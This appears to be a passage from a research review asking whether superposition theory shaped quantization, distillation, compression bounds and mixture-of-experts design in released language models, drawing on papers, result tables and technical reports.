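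Adler and Shavit's construction, which nearly reaches the bound, needs only a constant number of bits per parameter on average. Computing in superposition can therefore work at low precision in principle, but the result does not establish whether the constant is closer to 4 bits or 40.

The bound does not cover activations, which many methods also quantize. Shi and colleagues give a similar count for them. If each of m numbers lies between −R and R, and two values must differ by at least δ to be distinguishable, the layer can carry at most

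m log₂(1 + 2R/δ)

bits. With 15 levels per number, about what 4 bits provide, 4,096 dimensions carry some 16,000 bits. Recording which 1% of 89,000 features are active takes about 7,200 bits, so 4-bit activations pass easily. Three levels per number would fail, with 6,500 bits. This count ignores the strengths of the features and whether the next layer could read such a code.

### Compression bounds without superposition

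*Theoretical Compression Bounds for Wide Multilayer Perceptrons* (El Cheairi, Gamarnik and Mazumder, 2025) proves how much precision is enough. Its procedure repeatedly picks the weight whose rounding would change the loss least, and leaves about 1% of the weights unrounded. It rounds each chosen weight at random to one of the two nearest allowed levels, with probabilities that make its expected value equal the original weight. If the levels are 0.4 and 0.6, a weight of 0.45 becomes 0.4 three times out of four and 0.6 otherwise. On average, this cancels the first-order effect on the loss.

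They prove that the added error can be arbitrarily small if the layers are wide enough and have suitable shapes, such as many more inputs than outputs. They do not assume that features are rare. The allowed ratio of outputs to inputs grows with the square of the number of quantization levels, so it is 256 times as high for 8-bit weights as for 4-bit weights. But the limit on this ratio also depends on an unspecified constant, and the error bound can grow quickly with depth. With the weight sizes that El Cheairi and colleagues measured in TinyBERT, a small language model, the bound grows about thirtyfold per layer.

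In *Quantization vs Pruning*, Kumar and Natale (2025) study when rounding and pruning can turn a large random network into an exact copy of a smaller target network. They build each target weight by choosing random weights that add up to it. A set of n numbers has 2ⁿ subsets, so being able to match every one of M possible values takes at least about log₂ M numbers. The random network must therefore be wider than the target by a factor proportional to the number of bits of precision, so an 8-bit target needs about twice the extra width of a 4-bit one.

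This is a counting argument, like Adler and Shavit's, but it concerns random networks instead of trained ones. El Cheairi and colleagues come closer to the practical problem because they compress a trained network and require only that its outputs stay nearly the same. Neither result gives the number of bits a particular language model needs.

### A minimum width for distilled students

In *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) derive a prediction about distillation directly from the toy models. They propose that small distilled models (students) stop improving before they match the larger models they imitate (teachers) because the students have too few dimensions for the teachers' features.

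Suppose the teacher has F features, numbered from most to least important, with feature sparsity S. Sarkar and Deka take the storage formula from compressed sensing and set its unknown constant to one. Each dimension of the student can then hold

g(S) = 1/[(1 − S) ln(1/(1 − S))]

features. A student with d dimensions keeps the d × g(S) most important features and loses the rest, so its loss is at least

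L = Σ Iᵢ E[xᵢ²], summed over the lost features,

where Iᵢ is a feature's importance and E[xᵢ²] is its average squared strength. To keep every feature, the student needs F/g(S) dimensions.

The theorem assumes that the teacher's features are sparse, that the student gives its capacity to the most important ones, and that its hidden layer is the main bottleneck. The proof is a sketch, and it treats a formula that holds only up to a constant as an exact limit. The formula is also wrong for common features. Sarkar and Deka state that g is 1 when the sparsity S is 0, but their expression grows without limit as S approaches 0 and never falls below about 2.7.

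The first test of the prediction used 48 versions of the 2022 toy model. Predicted and measured losses had a correlation of 0.93, so the formula ranked the students well. Its accuracy is less clear, because the paper reports an average percentage error of 93.9% in one place and a median accuracy above 93% in another.

### Estimating the number of features

The real teacher was Pythia-410M, a language model with 1,024 dimensions. Sarkar and Deka trained sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features on three of its layers and counted the features that were active on more than one token in 100,000. Layer 12 had 28,665 of these, with an average of 218 active at once. With these values, the formula gives a minimum width of 1,065.

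The sparsity S comes from the same two counts, so the minimum width simplifies to

k ln(F/k),

where k is the average number of active features. Up to a constant, this is also the width at which the toy networks of Guo and colleagues began to represent every feature. The result depends mainly on k, which researchers influence when they decide how strongly to penalize active features in the autoencoder. Halving k would reduce the minimum to about 610 dimensions. For layer 8, the paper gives k as about 7,400 when describing the training and as 235 in the results. The first figure would imply a minimum width of about 10,600, and the second gives 1,147.

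An estimate of 1,065 also exceeds the teacher's width of 1,024. Sarkar and Deka take this as confirmation that the teacher is in superposition, but 28,665 features in 1,024 dimensions would already show that. If the limit were exact, the teacher could not represent the features the autoencoder found in it.

### The distillation experiment

Sarkar and Deka distilled the teacher into five students, each with 24 layers, as in the teacher. They measured how far each student's predictions diverged from the teacher's, in nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). To convert the theorem's loss L into these units, they fitted the line 8.97L + 0.623 to the five results.

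| Student width | Parameters | Features lost, by the theorem | Loss from the fitted line | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 18 million | 25,219 | 1.336 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 45 million | 21,773 | 0.982 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 127 million | 14,881 | 0.723 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 247 million | 7,989 | 0.637 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 405 million | 1,097 | 0.624 | 0.586 |

The fit is close, but a formula with two adjustable numbers can fairly easily fit five steadily falling points. A power law in width, with three adjustable numbers and no feature counts, fits slightly better. The widest student also has 22 times as many parameters as the narrowest, so the experiment can't distinguish the effect of having too few dimensions from that of having too few weights.

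The constant part of the loss, which Sarkar and Deka call an architectural baseline, is a bigger problem for the theory. The widest student has the same width, depth and vocabulary as the teacher, so it could in principle copy the teacher's weights and reach a loss of zero. Its loss of 0.586 more likely reflects limited training. The narrower students may have been undertrained too, in which case their losses are not the lowest they could reach. Another 10,000 training steps lowered the narrowest student's loss by 2.8%.

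Sarkar and Deka also used linear probes to test for six broad concepts in the students. The narrowest student, which should have lost 88% of the features, still represented all six. A probe for French text, for instance, was 98.9% accurate on this student and 99.4% on the teacher. They suggest that the loss comes from thousands of finer features. Testing this would require checking whether individual features disappear in the predicted order as the student narrows, which they leave for future work.

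The toy models' influence can be traced in this method, which lets a developer estimate a student's loss before training it. However, Sarkar and Deka chose their five widths to test the formula and did not use it to design a better student.

### The outlier problem in quantization

The main difficulty in practical quantization is a few very large activation values. Suppose a layer outputs (20, 1, −1, 2), and a 4-bit scheme can store only whole multiples of a fixed step, from −7 to 7 times the step. To cover the 20, the step must be 20/7, or about 2.86. The 1 and −1 then round to 0, and the 2 rounds to 2.86.

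In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) examined these outliers. They use "feature" to mean one hidden dimension, not a property of the input. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, they found about 150,000 outliers per sequence of text, all in six dimensions. Setting those dimensions to zero raised perplexity by 600–1,000%, whereas doing the same to six random dimensions raised it by about 0.1%.

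Dettmers and colleagues developed LLM.int8() to fit large models into about half the memory. The method handles any dimension containing a value of 6 or more in 16 bits and the other 99.9% in 8 bits. For a model with 13 billion parameters, simple 8-bit rounding raised perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08, while LLM.int8() left it at 12.45. Their paper came out in August 2022, a month before the toy models paper, so the toy models did not influence it.

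GPTQ, released in October 2022, quantizes weights instead of activations. It rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts those not yet rounded to compensate for the error, much as SparseGPT does when it removes weights. GPTQ is based on Optimal Brain Surgeon, a pruning technique from the early 1990s that uses second-order information about the loss, so it too originated outside superposition research.

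### Removing outliers by rotation

*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami et al., 2024) rotates the activations so that no dimension has an unusually large value. It multiplies them by a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same size and differ only in sign. For a list of four numbers, each new number is half the sum of the old ones with some signs reversed, so (20, 1, −1, 2) becomes (11, 8, 10, 11). The step for 4-bit rounding falls from 2.86 to 1.57, and the total squared error from 2.73 to 0.35.

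The rotation need not change the model's output, because the next weight matrix can undo it. If h is the hidden vector, W is the next matrix and Q is the rotation, then

(WQᵀ)(Qh) = Wh.

Normalization between layers is compatible with rotation because it divides the vector by its length, which a rotation preserves. QuaRot first moves normalization's separate scale for each dimension into the neighboring weights. It can then build the residual stream's rotation into the weights in advance, so this rotation adds no computation when the model runs. Neurons inside a feed-forward block cannot be rotated freely, so QuaRot must apply an extra rotation there while the model is running.

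Using QuaRot to quantize weights, activations and the key-value cache to 4 bits raised the perplexity of Llama 2 7B from 5.47 to 6.10, and that of the 70B model from 3.32 to 3.79. Two earlier methods, SmoothQuant and OmniQuant, gave perplexities of 83.12 and 14.26 on the 7B model with 4-bit weights and activations. With QuaRot, one block of the 70B model processed prompts up to 3.33 times as fast.

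These figures are for weights rounded with GPTQ. With simple rounding, QuaRot's perplexity on the 7B model was 8.37. The parameter bound is the same for both versions because they use the same number of bits.

### The same symmetry, found separately

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues described this symmetry in December 2021, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The toy-model paper used it in 2022 to explain why features need not line up with individual dimensions of the residual stream. Ashkboos and colleagues used it to make rounding more accurate.

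The evidence suggests that the two fields began using rotations independently, which is unsurprising because the underlying mathematics is elementary. QuaRot's reference list includes neither of these interpretability papers. It credits two earlier compression methods, QuIP for the idea of rotating weights to spread out large values, and SliceGPT, a pruning method, for the idea of building rotations into a transformer. *DFRot* (2024) gives a similar history and adds SpinQuant, which learns a rotation instead of choosing one at random. *PrismQuant* (2026) also builds a shared rotation into the weights.

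Rotation also does not reduce superposition, because it preserves the angles between feature directions and therefore their interference before rounding. It tends to spread each feature over more dimensions, whereas designs such as SoLU are meant to concentrate features in single neurons.

### Why outliers favor particular dimensions

Outliers keep appearing in a few dimensions of the residual stream, which is odd if the stream can be rotated freely. He, Noci and colleagues (2024) investigated the cause in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*. Outliers appeared with every type of normalization they tried, but became much smaller when they replaced the normalization layers with other ways of keeping training stable.

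The optimizer also contributed to the outliers. Adam, the usual choice, adapts the learning rate of each weight separately, which makes the existing axes special even if the architecture does not. Optimizers that adapt to combinations of weights produced fewer outliers. With both changes, 8-bit rounding raised the perplexity of a 125-million-parameter model only from 14.71 to 14.87, compared with a rise from 16.00 to 63.4 for the standard design. This explanation of outliers does not involve a shortage of dimensions.

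Research on these axes provides the closest link between interpretability and quantization. He and colleagues note that Elhage and colleagues had reached the same conclusion about normalization in a similar experiment. *S2D* (2026), a method for making activations easier to quantize, cites Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. That study is about why particular dimensions stand out, not how many features a layer can hold, so the citation is not evidence that superposition theory shaped the method.

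Two topic searches of arXiv found no quantization method derived from the toy models. One combined quantization with superposition or sparse-autoencoder features, and the other combined it with privileged bases and outliers. The searches did not cover company websites or news, so such a method could still exist.

### How rounding affects features

The same search found one direct experiment on how quantization affects features. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) rounded the weights of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, ran the same text through the original and rounded models, and read the features from both with a sparse autoencoder trained on the original. A feature counted as surviving if its activations in the two models correlated above 0.9.

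| Bits per weight | Pythia-70M: change in perplexity | Pythia-70M: features surviving | Gemma-2-2B: change in perplexity | Gemma-2-2B: features surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1.0% | 98.3% | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | +2.3% | 86.3% | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +14.7% | 62.4% | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +71.2% | 38.0% | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +371.1% | 14.5% | +46.1% | 12.4% |

At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved even though almost a fifth of its features fell below the threshold. Duan concludes that a good perplexity score does not show that findings about a full-precision model's features still hold after the model is quantized.

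The experiment is weaker evidence about how many bits a model needs. Duan used simple rounding, which does more damage than GPTQ at the same precision. Most of the features that failed at 6 bits still had correlations above 0.5, so rounding had degraded them without erasing them. Some may also have shifted direction slightly, in which case the original autoencoder would read them poorly even if the rounded model could still use them.

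Quantization did the most damage to features with weak activations. At 6 bits, only 5% of Gemma's features survived in the quarter with the lowest peak activation, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. Pruning to a similar perplexity damaged largely the same features. Weak signals would be vulnerable to almost any kind of noise, so this pattern does not show that superposition is responsible. To test that, researchers would need to measure how much each feature's direction overlaps with others, and check whether rounding does more damage to features with more overlap when activation strength is equal.

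## What the published record of released models shows, and what it could miss

Most designs with a traceable link to superposition research are small experiments. Companies that release a model's weights often also publish a technical report that gives the model's dimensions and some of the reasons for them. If superposition research had guided the choice of those dimensions, at least some of the reports would probably mention it.

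### A sample of open models

The sample consists of seven mixture-of-experts models. The oldest is DeepSeekMoE 16B. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *DeepSeekMoE*, along with the expert design that the Chinese company DeepSeek still uses. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company. The other five came out in 2026, and their developers describe them in *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *Kimi K3* (2026) and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

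| Model | Width of residual stream | Active / routed experts per layer | Number format | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 2,048 | 6 / 64 | Unquantized | Small experts specialize more, but very small ones run inefficiently |
| Kimi K2 | 7,168 | 8 / 384 | – | Lower loss for the same computation, weighed against infrastructure |
| Solar Open | – | 8 / 128 | – | Available chips and training time |
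| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4,096 | 6 / 256 | FP4 for experts, mostly FP8 elsewhere | Expert design kept from DeepSeek-V3; FP4 saves memory and computation |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7,168 | 6 / 384 | As for Flash | As for Flash |
| Kimi K3 | 7,168 | 16 / 896 | MXFP4 | Better scaling efficiency |
| A.X K2 | 7,168 | 8 / 256 | – | Shared expert and attention heads chosen for efficient inference |

All seven models also have one or two shared experts, which process every token. FP8 and FP4 store each number in 8 and 4 bits, and MXFP4 is a 4-bit format in which small blocks of numbers share a scaling factor. The formats for DeepSeek-V4 come from DeepSeek's download page, and the width and format of Kimi K3 come from SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*. A dash marks a detail that the search did not find.

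Other open models have similar numbers of experts. DeepSeek-V3 activates 8 of 256, and OLMoE activates 8 of 64. Qwen3-30B-A3B activates 8 of 128, according to *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026). OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b activates 4 of 128, which *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) links to running the model on local hardware. The search for stated reasons did not cover these four models' own reports.

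None of the text searched mentions superposition, polysemantic neurons or the toy models. This result is most certain for the paper by Dai and colleagues, because the search covered all of it, including the appendices and reference list. The closest that paper comes to a toy model is citing a 2023 mixture-of-experts study that tried to improve expert specialization on toy data. For Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4, the search covered the passages on experts and overall dimensions but not the reference lists. For the other models, it covered shorter passages or an abstract. Some of these reports may therefore cite the 2022 paper in the parts not searched.

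### Width gets the least explanation

Superposition theory makes its most specific predictions about width, the choice these developers explain least. *Kimi K2* and *DeepSeek-V4* report the number of dimensions but give no reason for it. The Solar Open team adjusted the number of layers to balance depth against width, but *Solar Open Technical Report* does not relate that balance to how many features the model can represent.

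Four of the seven models have a width of 7,168 dimensions, although their total parameters range from 688 billion to 2.8 trillion. Copying probably explains part of this, since Moonshot based Kimi K2 on a design similar to DeepSeek-V3's. Moonshot then kept the same width for Kimi K3 while nearly tripling the total parameters. Under the 1/m law proposed by Liu and colleagues, the extra parameters would not reduce interference in the residual stream.

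The models' shapes are compatible with Liu and Gore's later formula. DeepSeekMoE 16B has about 73 dimensions per layer, DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 95, and Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and A.X K2 have about 118. All fall between 20 and 180, where the formula predicts little loss of performance. But the range is so wide that falling within it is weak evidence for the theory. Liu and Gore also estimated the range from ordinary models, not mixtures of experts.

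DeepSeek-V4 widens the residual stream in one sense. Between layers, it carries four lists of numbers instead of one, so the Pro model has 4 × 7,168 = 28,672 numbers for each token. Each layer receives a weighted sum of the four lists, which again has 7,168 numbers. *DeepSeek-V4* presents the method as an extension of earlier work called Hyper-Connections, which offered another way to scale a model with little extra computation but often made training unstable. DeepSeek restricted how the four lists mix so that repeated mixing could not amplify the signal. A designer worried about interference might well want the extra room too, but going by the published explanation, DeepSeek arrived at this design independently of the superposition work.

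According to SemiAnalysis, Kimi K3's routed experts work with 3,584 dimensions, half the model's width, and the model then projects their combined output back to 7,168. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* explains that in a conventional mixture, every selected expert receives the token's full vector, so traffic grows with the number of active experts. Kimi K2 sends 8 × 7,168 = 57,344 numbers per token to its routed experts, and Kimi K3 sends 16 × 3,584, the same total. Moonshot could therefore double the number of active experts without increasing this traffic. By the usual estimate for random directions, halving the dimensions doubles the average squared overlap, which would be a reason against this design if the main aim were to reduce interference.

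### How developers choose the number of experts

Moonshot chose the number of experts in Kimi K2 by fitting a scaling law. It trained small models that activated eight routed experts per token but had different total numbers of experts, so the computation per token stayed the same while the number of parameters grew. It repeated this with different amounts of training, fitted a curve to the losses, and used the curve to estimate how much computation each design would need to reach a given loss.

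*Kimi K2* defines sparsity as total experts divided by active experts, so a higher number means a smaller share of experts is active. The results below are for a target loss of 1.5.

| Total experts, with 8 active | Sparsity as Moonshot defines it | Computation needed, relative to Kimi K2's design |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 1.69 |
| 128 | 16 | 1.39 |
| 256 | 32 | 1.15 |
| 384 | 48 | 1.00 |

Going from 64 to 128 experts cuts the computation by 18%, going from 128 to 256 cuts it by another 17%, and going from 256 to 384 cuts it by another 13%. Adding experts was still reducing computation at 384, which is a sparsity of 48. Moonshot also tested a sparsity of 64 but chose 48 because more experts make the infrastructure more complex. Kimi's announcement of the model also cites a scaling-law analysis that favored more expert sparsity as the basis for the decision.

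A developer can use this method without knowing why more experts help, but it relies on extrapolating from much smaller training runs. Moonshot's trials used roughly 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations each, while training Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10²⁴, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token. Fitting one scaling law can also take many trials. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports training 150 mixture-of-experts models from scratch to fit one, with 8 to 512 experts and up to 79 billion total parameters. A reliable theory could reduce the number of trials or make the extrapolation safer, but none of the explanations in the sample uses superposition theory in this way.

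The published evidence for Kimi K3 is less specific. Kimi (2026) reports that the model scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, and attributes this to the combined effect of new attention methods, sparser experts, and better data and training. The figure therefore does not show how much the sparser experts contributed.

### Ablations and hardware limits

Moonshot decided how many attention heads Kimi K2 should have by running an ablation, a test that changes one part of a design and holds the rest fixed. Doubling the number of heads lowered the loss by only 0.5% to 1.2%. But with 384 experts and a context of 128,000 tokens, going from 64 to 128 heads would have increased the computation for running the model by 83%. Moonshot chose 64, half as many as in DeepSeek-V3.

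Sometimes the compute budget largely determines a model's size before any experiment. The Solar Open team had 480 NVIDIA B200 chips, wanted to train on 20 trillion tokens within three months, and judged that about 100 billion total parameters, with 10 billion active, would be feasible. By the same estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, training would take 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 320 trillion per second on each chip for 90 days. Twice as many active parameters would have required twice the chips or twice the time. The finished model has 12 billion active parameters. *Solar Open Technical Report* adds that activating fewer or smaller experts would have been more efficient but risked worse performance.

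Communication between chips also limits expert sparsity. Developers usually spread the experts over many chips and send each token to the chips that hold its experts. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) cites reports that communication overhead often determines how small a share of experts a large deployment can activate. Batch size is another limit. If a batch contains 100,000 tokens and the router spreads them evenly, each expert in Kimi K2 receives about 2,100 of them. With ten times as many experts, each would receive about 210, and chips multiply such small batches less efficiently. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* explains that the theoretical saving in computation then no longer shortens the running time.

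The clearest reason to use low-precision numbers is to save memory. Based on the published dimensions of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, its routed experts hold about 1.55 trillion of its 1.6 trillion parameters. They take up roughly 1,550 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight and half that at 4 bits, not counting scaling factors. During post-training, DeepSeek trained the model to tolerate 4-bit experts. *DeepSeek-V4* notes that current chips multiply FP4 by FP8 numbers no faster than FP8 by FP8, though future chips could be a third more efficient at it. DeepSeek also pointed out that the much smaller DeepSeekMoE 16B fits on a single 40-gigabyte chip without quantization.

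DeepSeek also adopts methods without a theory, about superposition or anything else, that explains why they work. While training DeepSeek-V4, its engineers found that sudden jumps in the loss always accompanied outliers in the mixture-of-experts layers, and that routing seemed to make the outliers worse. They found two remedies. One chooses experts using a slightly older version of the model's parameters, and the other limits how large certain values inside the experts can get. They write that it "remains an open question" why these methods work.

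### DeepSeekMoE's argument about mixed knowledge

One argument in the sample does resemble superposition theory. If a layer has only 8 or 16 experts, the tokens that reach any one expert will cover many kinds of knowledge. The expert must then store "vastly different types of knowledge" in its parameters, knowledge that is hard to use at the same time. Dai and colleagues call this problem knowledge hybridity. They also describe knowledge redundancy, in which several experts learn the same common knowledge.

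To address the first problem, they split each expert into several smaller ones and activate proportionally more of them. For instance, a layer with 16 experts that activates 2 becomes a layer with 64 experts, each a quarter of the size, that activates 8. The parameter count and computation stay the same, but the possible combinations of active experts rise from 120 to about 4.4 billion. To address the second, they set aside shared experts to hold common knowledge.

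Mixed knowledge in an expert resembles polysemanticity in a neuron. In both cases, a network has too few units for what it must represent, so each unit serves several unrelated purposes. But the experts that Dai and colleagues describe each contain many neurons, so one expert could store knowledge of law and chemistry in separate, monosemantic neurons. It would then have mixed knowledge without superposition.

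The two accounts also differ on when sharing is harmful. According to the toy models, unrelated features can share neurons with little harm if they are rarely active together. Law and chemistry seldom appear in the same sentence, so they should be good candidates for sharing, but Dai and colleagues treat such a mixture as the problem. Splitting experts also changes neither the total number of neurons nor the number that run on each token. It only lets the router choose more precisely which neurons run.

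Superposition theory can still explain why that precision helps, because smaller experts bring a model closer to the ideal that Elhage and colleagues described, in which only active neurons use computation. But Dai and colleagues do not make this argument. They trace their work to earlier mixture-of-experts models and credit previous researchers with a prototype of the shared expert. In the first version of their paper, they note that one of those groups approached the shared expert from an engineering perspective, while their own approach was from an "algorithmic standpoint".

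The experiments are stronger evidence for the design than for the diagnosis. They compared models with about 2 billion total parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens.

| Model | Share of expert parameters active | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GShard, an earlier design with 16 experts | 1/8 | 1.867 |
| GShard with experts 1.5 times as large | 1/8 | 1.808 |
| DeepSeekMoE, with 1 shared and 63 routed experts | 1/8 | 1.808 |
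| Sixteen full-sized experts, all always active | All | 1.806 |

Splitting the experts and sharing one of them helped as much as making every expert 50% larger. Running every expert on every token (last row) used almost six times the computation of DeepSeekMoE and lowered the loss by only 0.002. At this scale, most expert neurons apparently did little for any given token, which is the assumption behind the 2022 argument.

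Ablations separated the effects of the two changes. Adding a shared expert improved results on most benchmarks, and splitting each expert into two and then four improved them further. Dai and colleagues also disabled the routed experts that the router ranked highest for each token. This hurt DeepSeekMoE's performance more than that of the larger GShard model, which is evidence that DeepSeekMoE's experts were less redundant. These experiments did not measure how many kinds of knowledge each expert holds, so the claim that smaller experts hold less mixed knowledge remains a plausible inference. Ye and colleagues later found that experts were still polysemantic in models with 32 to 128 experts per layer.

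Dai and colleagues found that smaller experts always improved performance, but they stopped at a quarter of the standard size because very small experts run less efficiently. They therefore arrived independently at a design the theory would support, through an argument about specialization, a set of ablations and a hardware limit. According to DeepSeek (2026), DeepSeek-V4 retains the same framework from DeepSeek-V3.

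### What engineers already did before 2022

All the main design choices were in use before *Toy Models of Superposition* appeared in September 2022.

Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and colleagues proposed mixtures of experts in 1991, and Noam Shazeer and colleagues applied them to large language models in 2017. In January 2021, *Switch Transformers* reported that increasing the number of experts from 2 to 256 steadily improved a language model while the computation per token stayed the same. Moonshot's sparsity law, published four years later, is the same kind of result. The largest of the 2021 models activated one expert in 256, or 0.4%, compared with 1.8% in Kimi K3. The recent models are far larger, but engineers had explored this range of expert sparsity before the toy models existed.

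In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues described Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method that removes the weights that matter least to the loss. Optimal Brain Surgeon, the technique behind GPTQ, followed a few years later. In 2015, Song Han and colleagues combined pruning and quantization in *Deep Compression*, and Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues gave distillation its modern form.

As for width, researchers had long known that larger networks tend to perform better, and in 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured how a language model's loss falls with its number of parameters, training data and computation. DeepMind's Chinchilla study revised their results in early 2022. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that early work on mixtures of experts had scaled models by rules of thumb rather than carefully measured scaling laws. Developers already used such laws for ordinary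 models, and Moonshot's method extends that approach to experts.

Given these dates, the toy models cannot have led to any of the basic techniques, but they could have influenced particular settings later, such as the move from 8 or 16 large experts to hundreds of small ones.

### What a clear trace looks like

The development of sparse autoencoders is an example of what to look for. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes how it began with a hypothesis about how networks represent features, moved to a test in a toy model, and led to a practical tool for analyzing large models. The paper recommends this pattern for other interpretability research.

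The documents support each step of this account. The 2022 paper described how one might recover overlapping features from a trained network, and researchers at Conjecture and Anthropic then credited it in writing for their work on sparse autoencoders. The method also fits the theory closely. A sparse autoencoder has more features than the layer has dimensions and activates only a few at a time, and these are the conditions under which superposition occurs in the toy models.

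Barez and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders build directly on decades of research into sparse coding and dictionary learning, going back at least to Bruno Olshausen and David Field in 1996. The toy models therefore did not supply the technique, but they gave interpretability researchers a reason to apply it to a new problem. Superposition research could conceivably have influenced architecture in the same way, by giving engineers a new reason to use mixtures of experts or wider layers. If it did, there should be similar evidence, such as a developer's statement that the theory suggested a change, followed by a test of that change.

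Developers do leave traceable evidence when they borrow from one another. *A.X K2 Technical Report* states that Kimi's empirical findings informed its choice of 64 attention heads and a shared expert. That sentence identifies the source, the design change and the reason, so it meets the standard for traceable influence. Among compression methods, Whisper has a comparable statement about Wasserstein neurons, but nGPT's designers gave reasons unrelated to superposition.

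### How much the silence counts

How strongly the lack of any mention of superposition suggests that it had no influence depends on how openly developers report their influences. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 20% chance that superposition research influenced a particular design. If the developers would have mentioned such an influence 70% of the time, their silence lowers the chance to about 7%. If they would have mentioned it only 10% of the time, their silence lowers it to about 18%.

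Open-weight developers are probably closer to the first case. They explain many of their choices and credit ideas from competitors. *DeepSeek-V4*, for example, cites OpenAI for the method of limiting values inside the experts, and other researchers for the Muon optimizer and Hyper-Connections. The same engineers seem to have little reason to hide the influence of a well-known public paper.

A technical report is still a better record of the tests a design passed than of where the idea came from. An engineer at Moonshot might have read the toy-model paper, concluded that rare features should have their own neurons, and suggested trying more experts. If the team had then run the same scaling experiments and reported only those, the published account would be the same. For Kimi K2, though, this possibility adds little to the explanation, because *Switch Transformers* had already given engineers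 good reason to try more experts.

### Companies that publish little

The leading American companies disclose little about the architecture of their main models, so their silence is much less informative. Anthropic is the most important case, because an idea about superposition could easily have reached the people there who decide how to train Claude. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Dario Amodei co-wrote "Toy Models of Superposition", and all three had also worked on the 2020 scaling laws.

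The company may also have better methods that it does not publish. Some of them could derive from superposition research without anyone outside knowing.

Neither point is evidence that this happened. Shared authorship shows only that the company had the opportunity to use the theory. It could equally reflect influence in the other direction, since the scaling laws came two years before the toy models. Anthropic's published work on redesigning networks suggests that the theory did not have a large influence. By 2023, its interpretability researchers had stopped trying to design networks without superposition. The company could still have made a separate, unpublished effort to use superposition to improve performance.

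Open models give a rough idea of how much closed companies could gain from any unpublished use of superposition theory. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that its strongest model trails the best closed models in reasoning by about three to six months, and the published reasons for its design do not involve superposition. The gap also reflects the closed companies' other advantages, including more computing power, so there is limited room for a decisive private use of the theory. The estimate is DeepSeek's own and dates from April 2026, and open developers may have learned from closed models in ways they do not report. Still, this suggests that a developer can get close to the frontier without relying on superposition theory.

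### What interpretability researchers say about capabilities

Interpretability researchers make modest claims about their effect on model design. Elhage and colleagues wrote in the introduction to their paper that their results "might also suggest a theory for the performance of mixture of experts models". Such a theory would explain existing models, and they added later in the paper that it did not change the case for using mixture of experts models to gain capabilities. In the survey by Mosbach and colleagues, researchers rated the engineering of large language models as the area that interpretability had affected least.

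Some research does aim to affect capabilities, including work by Liu and colleagues and the Sparse Expansion paper. Both offer proposals and experiments, but neither reports that a company has used its ideas in a released model.

Recent discussions of interpretability's risks give little prominence to the possibility that it might speed up AI development. Barez and colleagues group the risks under four headings, none of which refers to faster progress in capabilities: false confidence in incomplete explanations, failure in deployment, malicious use, and resources diverted from other work. This could mean that researchers see little sign of such an effect, or that the survey was concerned with other problems, since it asks whether understanding models makes them safer. Researchers also have reasons to misjudge their influence in either direction. A useful contribution to model design would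 help show the value of their work, but those who worry about the pace of AI development might prefer not to advertise one.
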